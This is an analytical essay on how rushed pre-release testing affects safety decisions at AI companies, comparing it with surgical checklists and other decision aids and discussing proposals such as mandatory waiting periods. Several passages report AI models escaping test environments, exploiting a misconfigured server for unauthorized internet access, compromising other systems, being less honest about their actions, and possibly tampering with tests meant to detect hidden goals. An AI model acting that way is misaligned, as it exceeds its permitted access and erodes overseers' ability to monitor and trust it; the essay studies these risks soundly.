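The risk also depends on which check people rush. If a rushed early review misses a fault, the final test may still catch it. No check follows the final test of a rocket joint, or of an AI model whose weights anyone will be able to download, so a fault missed there reaches the people who use the product.

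## Compressed schedules for releasing AI models

AI companies do some of their most important safety testing shortly before they release a model, so earlier delays cut into testing time, as they do in software development. Reports of rushed testing go back to 2024. But in August and September 2026, OpenAI paused training twice and dropped a model shortly before its planned launch, in each case because of safety concerns.

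### GPT-4o's week of testing

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI tested its new model GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. Its leaders had already set a May launch date, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," an anonymous source told The Washington Post, which reported that some of the safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests.

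OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been "stressful for our teams". A member of the testing team said that a week was enough to complete the tests but that the timing had been "squeezed". Nobody disputes that the tests were done in a week, but there is disagreement about whether the short schedule did any harm. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

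GPT-4o got more testing than "one week" suggests. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's tests and known risks, reports that more than 100 outside testers tried to provoke it into misbehaving (known as red teaming). They worked from early March to late June, starting with unfinished versions. Some of this work came after the May launch, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work.

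The testing team had also prepared by holding rehearsals for a few weeks and booking evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. But the testers had too little time with the new version, because it reached them late and the launch date did not move.

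### Testing times in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that eight OpenAI staff members and outside testers said they had "just days" for safety tests that would normally get "several months" (JikGuard, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months*, 2025). Some had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and one current tester called this "reckless" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*). The report also said that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025).

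Asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under it, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. But a company can follow that procedure in a week or in six months, so the policy doesn't address the complaint about compressed schedules.

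Anonymous sources are more likely to be unhappy than other staff, and the six months spent testing GPT-4 may be the wrong standard, because its testers faced a new kind of model and had few ready-made tests. Still, a cut from months to days is too big for a few disgruntled people to have imagined, and OpenAI had already admitted that one week of testing had been squeezed.

In its early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug its own tests, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". If the model had hidden goals, it could have tampered with the tools meant to detect them. Anthropic also warned that as schedules stay compressed, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

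Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking that having Opus 4.6 help repair its own tests posed no significant risk. It thought models trained by its usual methods were unlikely to have dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because that finding may rely partly on tests the model helped repair.

Outside evaluators seem to get even less time. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic now releases models a month or two apart and gives outside testers only days, which "is not enough time". The writer still expected that proper testing would have supported releasing Opus 4.6.

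METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) relied partly on preliminary results from evaluations that METR hadn't yet released. That is a weak sign of hurry, since researchers often share preliminary results. Anthropic published the sabotage report shortly after launching the model, so the public couldn't examine the argument until people were already using it.

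Longer access wouldn't solve every problem. Huo (2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their work with outside evaluators, but that there are many questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Companies could easily settle one part of the dispute by publishing the dates on which each outside group gained and lost access.

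### Training runs and releases that OpenAI stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on Astra, a forthcoming model, because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models for that reason. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level in its safety policy, a level that requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

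On August 18 the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold after that, saying it wanted to take "the time necessary" to meet its standards, as quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

The next pause was shorter but broader. On September 20, a research model in training exploited a misconfigured server to get limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have. OpenAI's monitoring caught it, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, discusses the episode, and 金融界's *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the technical fault.

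Neither pause was a release decision. Pausing training doesn't guarantee testers more time. The September pause also stopped testing, so testers would have had less time than before if the company had kept its launch date.

The strongest counter-evidence came on September 28, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it within days or weeks. Researchers found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to proceed without asking the user's permission. It was also better at finishing long tasks on its own, so OpenAI gave up something valuable by delaying it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report (Beaumont, 2026), quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite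 meet the bar".

Late bad news can therefore stop a launch, but the circumstances here were unusually favorable for stopping. The results were clear because the model did worse than its predecessor on the same measures. AI security incidents that summer had made the danger vivid, and AI executives were due at the White House the next day. If pressure distorts judgment, it probably does so most when the results are ambiguous and nobody outside is paying attention.

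Frequent releases may also have made this decision easier. A company with a new model every month or two has less time to test each one, but it also loses less by skipping one. OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models instead.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed some models or released them to selected partners first. Anthropic argued in August that it didn't need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that is sound judgment or a reassurance that a company in a race would like to believe.

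### Doing more in less time

A short testing window can be long enough to find some faults in an AI model but not others. Defenders of short windows can reasonably argue that the number of days doesn't show how much testing was done, since a program can hold more conversations with a model overnight than a team of people could in months, and companies can run many tests at once.

Suppose ten testers each hold 40 conversations a day with a model for a five-day week, or 2,000 conversations in all. If the model does something dangerous in one conversation in 500, the testers have a 98% chance of seeing it at least once. If it does so in one in 5,000, their chance is 33%. Over six months, with 52,000 conversations, they would almost certainly see even the rarer behavior.

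An automated system that holds a million conversations overnight will also trigger rare faults, but it will catch only the kinds it was programmed to look for. If it can recognize 70% of the kinds of dangerous behavior that people can, it will miss the other 30% however long it runs. One night of automated testing would then catch about twice as many of the rare faults as a week of human testing, and using both would miss about 20%. Automation makes a short testing period much more effective, but still less effective than six months of human testing.

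The gap could be wider when the model does the checking, because thousands of copies of one model may all overlook the same danger, while people who misunderstand a danger make different mistakes. Some tests also can't be sped up. Anthropic, for example, has experts attempt dangerous biological tasks with a model's help to measure how much the model adds, and the experts can only work at human speed.

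Testing before the model is finished is a better reason to accept a short final testing window. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6 during training and used the highest score from any version as the result for each dangerous ability. Testing early leaves less to do at the end, but it works less well for faults that appear only in the last stage of training.

The other defense of a compressed schedule is that a company can correct its mistakes if it releases a model in stages. It might start with a few partners, watch what happens, and then open access to everyone or withdraw the model. This works while the company runs the model on its own computers, but the company can't undo harm that has already happened or take back copies that outsiders have downloaded.

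Partners also have to be able to find the problem. A few large companies with security departments may never use a model the way a lonely teenager or a criminal would, so a first month without reported problems is little evidence about the second. According to an article on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, limited access also delays benefits to everyone else, makes it harder to check a company's claims about its model, and favors those who get access.

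### Which effects a release schedule could produce

The next table lists eight effects of time pressure, stress or threat and compares the conditions each requires with those of a typical release.

| Effect | Conditions it needs | Does a release schedule meet them? | Direct evidence at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tests | A fixed date and tests that take time | Often | Good: staff accounts, partly confirmed by OpenAI |
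| Less deliberation over late results | Results that arrive just before the decision | Often | Some: OpenAI's advisers had limited time on GPT-4o |
| Early settling on "safe" | An existing opinion, a wish to have the matter settled, little accountability | Partly | Mixed |
| Narrowed attention | Strong arousal, or a limit too tight to look at everything | Seldom for deciders, sometimes for testers | None |
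| Stress-impaired reasoning | Acute stress around the time of a mentally demanding task | Sometimes for testers, seldom for deciders | None, beyond OpenAI's remark that a launch was stressful |
| Hypervigilance | A serious threat, hope of a better option and no time to find it | Seldom | None |
| Defensive avoidance | Serious risks either way and no hope of a better option | Plausibly, in a race | Indirect |
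| Threat rigidity | A threat to vital interests that people feel they can't control | Plausibly | None on how decisions changed |

A compressed schedule leaves time for fewer tests, whether or not stress affects anyone's judgment. Hurried testing also predictably underestimates models, because it takes work to find out what a model can do. In one of Anthropic's automated tests, Opus 4.6 scored more than twice as high with an experimental set of supporting tools as with the standard set. A team with no time to build better tools would have seen only the lower score and underestimated the model.

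**Less deliberation over late results.** OpenAI warned its Safety Advisory Group before GPT-4o's tests that the group would have limited time to analyze the results. Researchers suspect that drug reviews have a similarly hurried last stage. The fallback plan probably reduced the harm, because the advisers didn't have to weigh a bad result against canceling the launch. But it would have helped only with clearly alarming results. Nobody has compared the group's advice under tight and loose schedules.

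**Early settling on "safe".** Employees expected GPT-4o to pass, so they already had an opinion they could stick to. The launch party is fairly weak evidence that they settled early, because under the fallback plan OpenAI was going to launch some version of GPT-4o whatever the tests showed.

Anthropic had set benchmark scores below which it could easily conclude that a model could not automate a junior researcher's work. Opus 4.6 roughly reached those scores, and Anthropic then based its conclusion mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could fully replace a junior remote researcher with current or near-future tools, though some thought it could with powerful enough ones.

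The scores were a quick way to rule the ability out, so reaching them only meant that Anthropic had to look more closely. Anthropic also wrote the sabotage report that its policy requires for models over its threshold, so that compliance wouldn't depend on such a subjective judgment. A skeptic could still say that Anthropic changed the test once the model stopped passing it. The survey is the weakest part of the case because the respondents worked for a company that wanted to launch the model.

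Over several weeks, the closest equivalent to a pilot's narrowed perception under stress is testing for familiar dangers without looking for new ones. In 2026 Anthropic accidentally gave some models internet access during tests that were meant to run without it, and the models gained unauthorized access to other systems. Hurried staff might well overlook a setting like that, but so might unhurried staff, and no public evidence connects the mistake to a deadline.

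In experiments, stress reduces working memory only slightly on average. An executive who decides over several days can reread a written report rather than rely on memory. But an engineer debugging a test the night before the results are due has to keep a lot in mind, and even a small loss could let a faulty test through. Chronic stress seems less of a worry, since within the normal range it had no effect on reasoning in the best available study.

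Hypervigilance, a frantic search for any way out, requires a deadline that the decider believes is real and can't move. Most launch dates don't meet that condition because the company chose them. An alarm during training is more likely to meet it. Under rules OpenAI announced in August 2026, staff have 30 minutes to show that an alert about a model's behavior is false, or else they must pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). People may well panic in those 30 minutes. But panic is less likely to do lasting damage there than in US patent examination, because running out of time leads to a pause, whereas a patent examiner who runs out of time has to grant the patent.

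Staff at AI companies describe a race that comes close to meeting the conditions for defensive avoidance. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a consensus that no company could risk slowing down first.

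The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. The request is sensible if the problem requires coordination, though it could also be seen as passing responsibility to others, like the European leaders of 1914 who thought only the other side could prevent war. The signatories were probably not avoiding the subject, since they signed a public statement about it. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI paused on its own, so one company could go first, at least for two weeks.

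**Threat rigidity.** A few people already control safety decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer decide which safeguards a model needs, and at OpenAI, the leadership can overrule its advisers. These are standing arrangements, so they don't show that threat concentrated power. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI by August 2026, which could narrow the information its leaders get and may mean fewer people are willing to object. However, OpenAI was rewriting its safety policy that month, which is evidence against rigidity. It was doing so because most of the policy dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical.

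### Too little time, worse judgment or a deliberate trade

A company can release a model too early because it had too little time to test, because it misread the results, or because it understood the risk and accepted it. Each cause calls for a different remedy. The difference can be illustrated with a simple rule under which a company releases a model when p × H < B, where p is its estimate of the chance of a serious fault, H is the company's loss from such a fault, and B is its gain from launching now instead of waiting.

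With invented figures, if H is $2 billion and B is $60 million, the company launches when p is below 3%. If a thorough test would put p at 6%, the company should wait.

- With too little time to test, the company never learns the 6%. Its estimate stays near the average for models of this kind, which might be 2%, and it launches.
- With worse judgment, the company has the evidence for 6% but talks itself into 2%, and it launches.
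- In a deliberate trade, the company correctly believes 6%. But a rival is about to release something similar, which raises B to $200 million and the limit to 10%, and it launches.

The trade can be rational for the company and still be the worst of the three for everyone else, because H counts only the company's own losses. If most of the harm falls on other people, extra time and calmer executives won't help much, but laws or liability that raise H might.

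If pressure worsens judgment, people should make bad decisions as a launch approaches. A schedule that managers shortened months earlier, when nobody was in a hurry, looks more like a trade-off or bad planning. GPT-4o fits this second pattern better, since leaders set the date before the tests, and in April the testing team foresaw the short schedule and planned around it. Accounts from former staff also support this reading. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and William Saunders described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

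None of these people described colleagues who were too stressed to think. That is weak evidence that stress didn't affect the decisions, because people who settle a question too early usually feel they have considered it enough.

A company could test the other explanations directly:

- **Finish the skipped tests after release.** If they regularly turn up problems that would have changed the decision, lack of time was doing harm.
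- **Have people with no launch ahead of them read the same results.** Someone would remove the dates and the final decision from the file first. If these readers consistently see more danger than the original group did, the launch date was probably affecting judgment. The readers would have to be as skilled as the original group, and they shouldn't know how the model turned out.
- **Write down p before each release.** Suppose a company puts the risk at 5% for each of 40 releases, and six turn out to have serious faults. If 5% had been right, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so its judgment was probably too rosy. If it had written 15% each time, six faults would be exactly what it expected, and it would have accepted the risk knowingly. If faulty models had received no higher estimates than sound ones, its tests were telling it very little.

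The last method is slow even for a company that releases a model every month or two, and it only works if serious faults come to light. Executives may also hesitate to write down a number that could later be read out in court. Without records of this kind, outsiders mostly have to guess how companies make release decisions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra but wanted "a way to determine how these decisions were made".

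### Nobody has measured the deciders

Nobody seems to have measured the stress, attention or judgment of the people who decide whether to release AI models. The evidence about them is news reports based on a few anonymous sources, remarks by people who had resigned, and statements by the companies. Anthropic's survey of 16 people covered what the model could do, not how rushed they felt. *Pacing the Frontier* has far more signatories, but as a petition it can't show how many employees disagree or whether the pressure changed any particular decision. OpenAI's testing team said after GPT-4o that it was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", but the company doesn't seem to have published a review of what went wrong.

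Nearly all the firsthand accounts of time pressure come from testers, who had days to do their work. The executives who chose the release dates may not have felt short of time, and their decisions may depend on factors other than stress. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that how long companies' efforts to slow down last, and how robust they are, will depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's behavior.

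## Methods for protecting decisions from time pressure

A company can prepare its staff for stress, change the steps they follow, give them more time, or settle part of a decision in advance. Researchers have tested some of these methods carefully, but mostly on anxious students and surgical teams.

### Training people for stress

The best-studied form of stress exposure training is stress inoculation training, which psychologists developed in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Trainees learn what stress does to them, practice ways of coping, such as relaxing or challenging anxious thoughts, and then use these skills under increasingly realistic conditions. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders, Driskell and colleagues, 1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 people. Training correlated with less anxiety about a particular task, such as an exam (0.51),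 less general anxiety at the time (0.37), and better performance (0.30). The performance correlation means that the average trained person did better than roughly 73% of untrained people.

Only 11 of the 70 results in the analysis were for performance, and only one of those came from outside a laboratory. Nine of the 11 compared trainees with people who got no attention, so part of the benefit could come from taking part in any program. Extra sessions made people less anxious but didn't improve their performance, so an executive who becomes calmer may not decide any better.

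Practicing a stressful task by acting it out had a correlation of 0.48 with performance, compared with 0.16 for imagining it. This favors realistic rehearsals like those OpenAI's testers held before GPT-4o arrived, although those rehearsals didn't give the testers more days for testing.

An easier way to prepare is to make an if-then plan, which sets out beforehand what to do if something specific happens, such as "if a tester reports a new dangerous ability, I will read the transcripts before I talk to anyone about the launch". This should help under stress because carrying out a choice already made takes little working memory. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer pioneered research on these plans, but most of it concerns personal goals such as exercising. The bad news a committee receives is also often too ambiguous to trigger a plan.

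### Checklists in the operating room

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient left the room. Deaths fell from 1.5% of about 3,700 patients before the change to 0.8% of about 4,000 after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%.

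After one hospital introduced a surgical checklist, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Timely antibiotics are a plausible way for a checklist to save lives. At another hospital, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7%. Better teamwork, chance or some other change at the hospital could explain that drop.

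Most of these operations were not emergencies. *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists* (2013), by Alexander Arriaga and colleagues, comes closer to testing decisions under pressure. In the trial, 17 teams went through 106 simulated crises, such as a cardiac arrest, half with checklists and half from memory (HealthDay's *Checklists Up Performance in Operating-Room Crises*). Teams with checklists were three-quarters less likely to miss a key life-saving step (Harvard's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises*).

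This is the best trial of any method here, because the researchers assigned the checklists at random and the teams had little time. The crises were also rare for any one clinician, as major launches are for an executive. But Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Checklists in operating rooms improve performance during crises* (2013) warns that real teams might not follow the lists as well as teams in a simulator did. The trial also used emergencies that doctors understand well enough to write instructions for. A checklist written for a different emergency can waste time, as one did on Flight 1549.

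### Why Ontario found no clear benefit

From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 100,000 operations before 101 hospitals adopted the checklist with a similar number afterward. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not a statistically significant change, and complications hardly changed.

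Deaths may still have fallen, since the confidence interval runs from 20% lower to 3% higher odds of death. A fall of 0.06 percentage points would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. But the interval rules out anything like the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported.

There are several possible reasons for the gap:

- Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve. Many items on the list were already standard practice there. In the earlier study, deaths at the four hospitals in rich countries fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also be chance.
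- The eight hospitals put more effort into it. Each had a local leader for the project, and the researchers showed these leaders where their hospital was falling short. Ontario's hospitals were following a government policy, though 97 of the 101 did run some kind of training or special program.
- Ontario's hospitals may have ticked boxes. Almost all the large community hospitals reported using the checklist in 99% or 100% of operations. In the earlier study, which measured what teams did, they completed all six tracked steps for only 57% of patients even with the checklist.
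- The first study may have overstated the benefit. It had only about 56 deaths before the change and 32 after, and no comparison group.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues favor the last explanation. They say hospitals tend to skip the checklist for their sickest patients, which makes it look more effective in any study that counts only operations with a completed list. This is a good objection to some studies, but not to the one by Haynes and colleagues, who enrolled every eligible patient in turn. Urbach and colleagues are right, however, that neither study can separate the checklist's effect from the effects of everything else that changed.

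For a company under pressure, a checklist helps most when people are forgetting steps they know how to do. It helps much less when they already do those steps, or when someone only checks that they filled in the form.

### Pre-mortems, dissent and decision aids

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed badly, and each member writes down why. Gary Klein, who studied the fire officers, popularized the method, which resembles the way those officers pictured an action going wrong before they took it. It should help keep a team from settling on a plan too early, because people who are sure of the plan have to argue against it, and those with doubts can raise them without seeming disloyal. The evidence for it is limited, because studies have mostly measured whether people think of more reasons for failure or become less confident, not whether their projects turn out better.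 A pre-mortem the day before launch would also raise worries that nobody has time to investigate.

Structured dissent gives someone the job of arguing against the group's preferred option. Hurried groups tend to think worse of dissenters, but an assigned critic can point to the role as the reason for objecting. The method is weaker because everyone knows the critic is playing a part. Much of the research uses invented business cases, in which participants' careers are not at stake. Outside evaluators who work inside a company could be a stronger form of dissent, since they gain nothing from a launch. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has begun working with such evaluators and wants the law to require them.

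Decision aids, such as scoring tables and standard forms, mainly help with narrowed attention. Experiments by Bobadilla-Suarez and Love suggest that the layout of these aids matters a great deal. For a release decision, a useful form might list the tests that nobody ran next to the ones that passed. Nobody seems to have tried such a form in a controlled study.

### Changing the schedule

General slack, meaning time in a plan that nobody has assigned to a task, tends to disappear before testing begins if it is placed at the start of a project. A minimum testing period, counted from the day the testers receive the finished product, is safer. The best evidence that extra time helps comes from a reform that gave US patent examiners more hours.

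The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI came close to that with GPT-5 in 2025, when the evaluator METR got access four weeks before release and spent three of those weeks testing.

Deadlines can also bunch decisions together, as with the December rush in drug approvals. Cohen, Gurun and Li outline two remedies in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Regulators could be required to spread approvals more evenly over the year, or to put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval.

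Neither monthly approval quotas nor a holding tank has been tested in a trial. Quotas might only replace one annual rush with twelve monthly ones, since approvals already jump in the last ten days of each month. The holding tank looks better because it would delay only the drugs most likely to have had a hurried review. The second reviewers would have to be unaware of the first verdict, or they might just confirm it.

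### A compulsory wait for new AI models

Testing a model before public release doesn't cover the period when the company's own staff are already using it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that internal use can pose unacceptable risks, and that thieves could steal even an unused model. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against holding back public release without also slowing development and internal use.

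*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 11, 2026) proposes a fixed waiting period before a developer's staff can put a new AI model to general use. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a set number of calendar days after that, perhaps 10 at first and later up to 90, staff could use that copy of the model only for safety testing. Training could continue during the wait, because blocking it would give developers a reason to save fewer copies for testing and would let improved methods pile up, which could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumed. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named copy early to deal with a specific incident.

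The proposal leaves several problems open:

- **Which models it covers.** It applies to models "substantially more capable" than the last one to complete a wait. The developer makes the first judgment, before most of the testing, and hurried tests tend to underestimate a model.
- **What counts as safety testing.** Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the tests of Opus 4.6. The rule might allow this, although it is one of the riskier uses.
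- **Whether the wait is long enough.** Ten calendar days contain only six to eight working days, far short of the European guideline. Some faults appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together.
- **What happens at the end.** A wait guarantees time but doesn't require anyone to use it well or to act on what the tests find. If managers plan to start using the model on day 11, day 10 becomes one more deadline.

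On November 30, Anthropic announced a narrower version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first.

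The wait is mainly meant to slow down AI's improvement of itself, and critics have judged it on that. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a permanent 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the legal version by about two months. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes six more generations of models, over which the waits would add up to 12 weeks.

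Anthropic could help determine whether waiting two weeks improves decisions by having its testers record the day they find each serious fault. If they kept finding serious faults steadily through the second week, that would show that the wait was useful but too short.

### Fixing a date or fixing a condition

Precommitment means setting a rule in advance instead of relying on judgment when the decision comes. A company can fix a date ("we launch on May 13") or a condition ("we launch when the model passes these tests"). If the work runs late, a company that fixed the date launches with less evidence, while one that fixed the condition launches later.

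The ten testers in the earlier example hold 2,000 conversations with a model in a week. If the model does nothing dangerous in any of them, the company can be 95% confident that it behaves dangerously in fewer than one conversation in about 670. (In general, *n* clean conversations rule out rates above about 3/*n*.) If the company has to launch in a week, it must settle for that. If it had instead promised to show that the rate was below one in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 clean conversations, which would take the same testers seven and a half weeks.

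Setting conditions early helps because people know less about which answer they will want. No rival has just announced a product, and the company has not yet invited anyone to a launch event. In the earlier release-rule example, a company knowingly accepted a 6% risk because a rival was about to launch. A 3% limit, written down months before and enforced, would have stopped the release.

That limit would not have helped a company that had talked itself into an estimate of 2%, or one that had never run the tests. A condition protects against bad judgment only if it depends on something people can observe, such as the number of tests completed or the number of failures.

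One objection to setting conditions while calm is that they may not fit what happens later. OpenAI, for example, had to rewrite its 2023 safety policy in 2026. A strict rule could also block a release that would make people safer, such as a model that fixes a fault in the one already on sale.

The more serious objection is that time pressure can also lead people to get around the rule. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers avoided their own rule by refusing to classify the foam loss as an anomaly. Anthropic may have been right to turn to other evidence once Opus 4.6 reached its benchmark scores, but a company trying to avoid its own rule would have done the same.

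Vague conditions are easier to bend than specific ones. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Anthropic has put off a training run by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). This condition is better than a fixed restart date because poor progress can extend the delay. But outsiders can't tell what would satisfy the company, so they can't tell whether it has kept its word.

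A rule is harder to drop when someone else enforces it. Amodei wants governments to be able to block AI models that present an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this but thinks that contested judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so weak, and prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Such limits are easier to check, but they don't depend on how safe a particular model is, and this tradeoff will remain until the tests improve.

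It is also hard to persuade a company in a race to accept strict conditions. *Proposal*, a forum post, suggested that AI companies promise to pause if a model argued for its own improvement. It also considered a stronger version, with no release until better safety tools existed, but judged it too costly for companies to accept.

### Which method suits which problem

No one has tested any of these methods on AI release decisions, or in a controlled trial on comparable decisions such as mergers or military action.

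| Method | Problem it addresses | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Stress training | Impaired reasoning under acute stress | 11 performance results, nearly all from laboratories |
| If-then plans | Panic, forgetting what to do | Mostly studies of personal goals |
| Checklists | Skipped steps | Randomized trial in simulated crises, mixed results in real surgery |
| Pre-mortems | Early settling on an answer | Small studies of confidence and reasons |
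| Structured dissent | Early settling, silenced doubts | Mostly experiments on invented cases |
| Decision aids | Narrowed attention | Laboratory experiments on layout |
| Minimum testing time | Fewer tests, rushed interpretation | Patent examiners given more hours |
| Smoothing and second review | Decisions bunched before a date | None |
| Waiting period before internal use | Use of a model before anyone has tested it | None, though Anthropic has announced a trial |
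| Conditions fixed in advance | Standards that slip as a launch nears | Case histories only |

The table has no method for defensive avoidance, in which people have given up on finding a better option. They may need a prepared alternative more than extra time. A company can arrange that alternative months ahead, as OpenAI did with its fallback version of GPT-4o.
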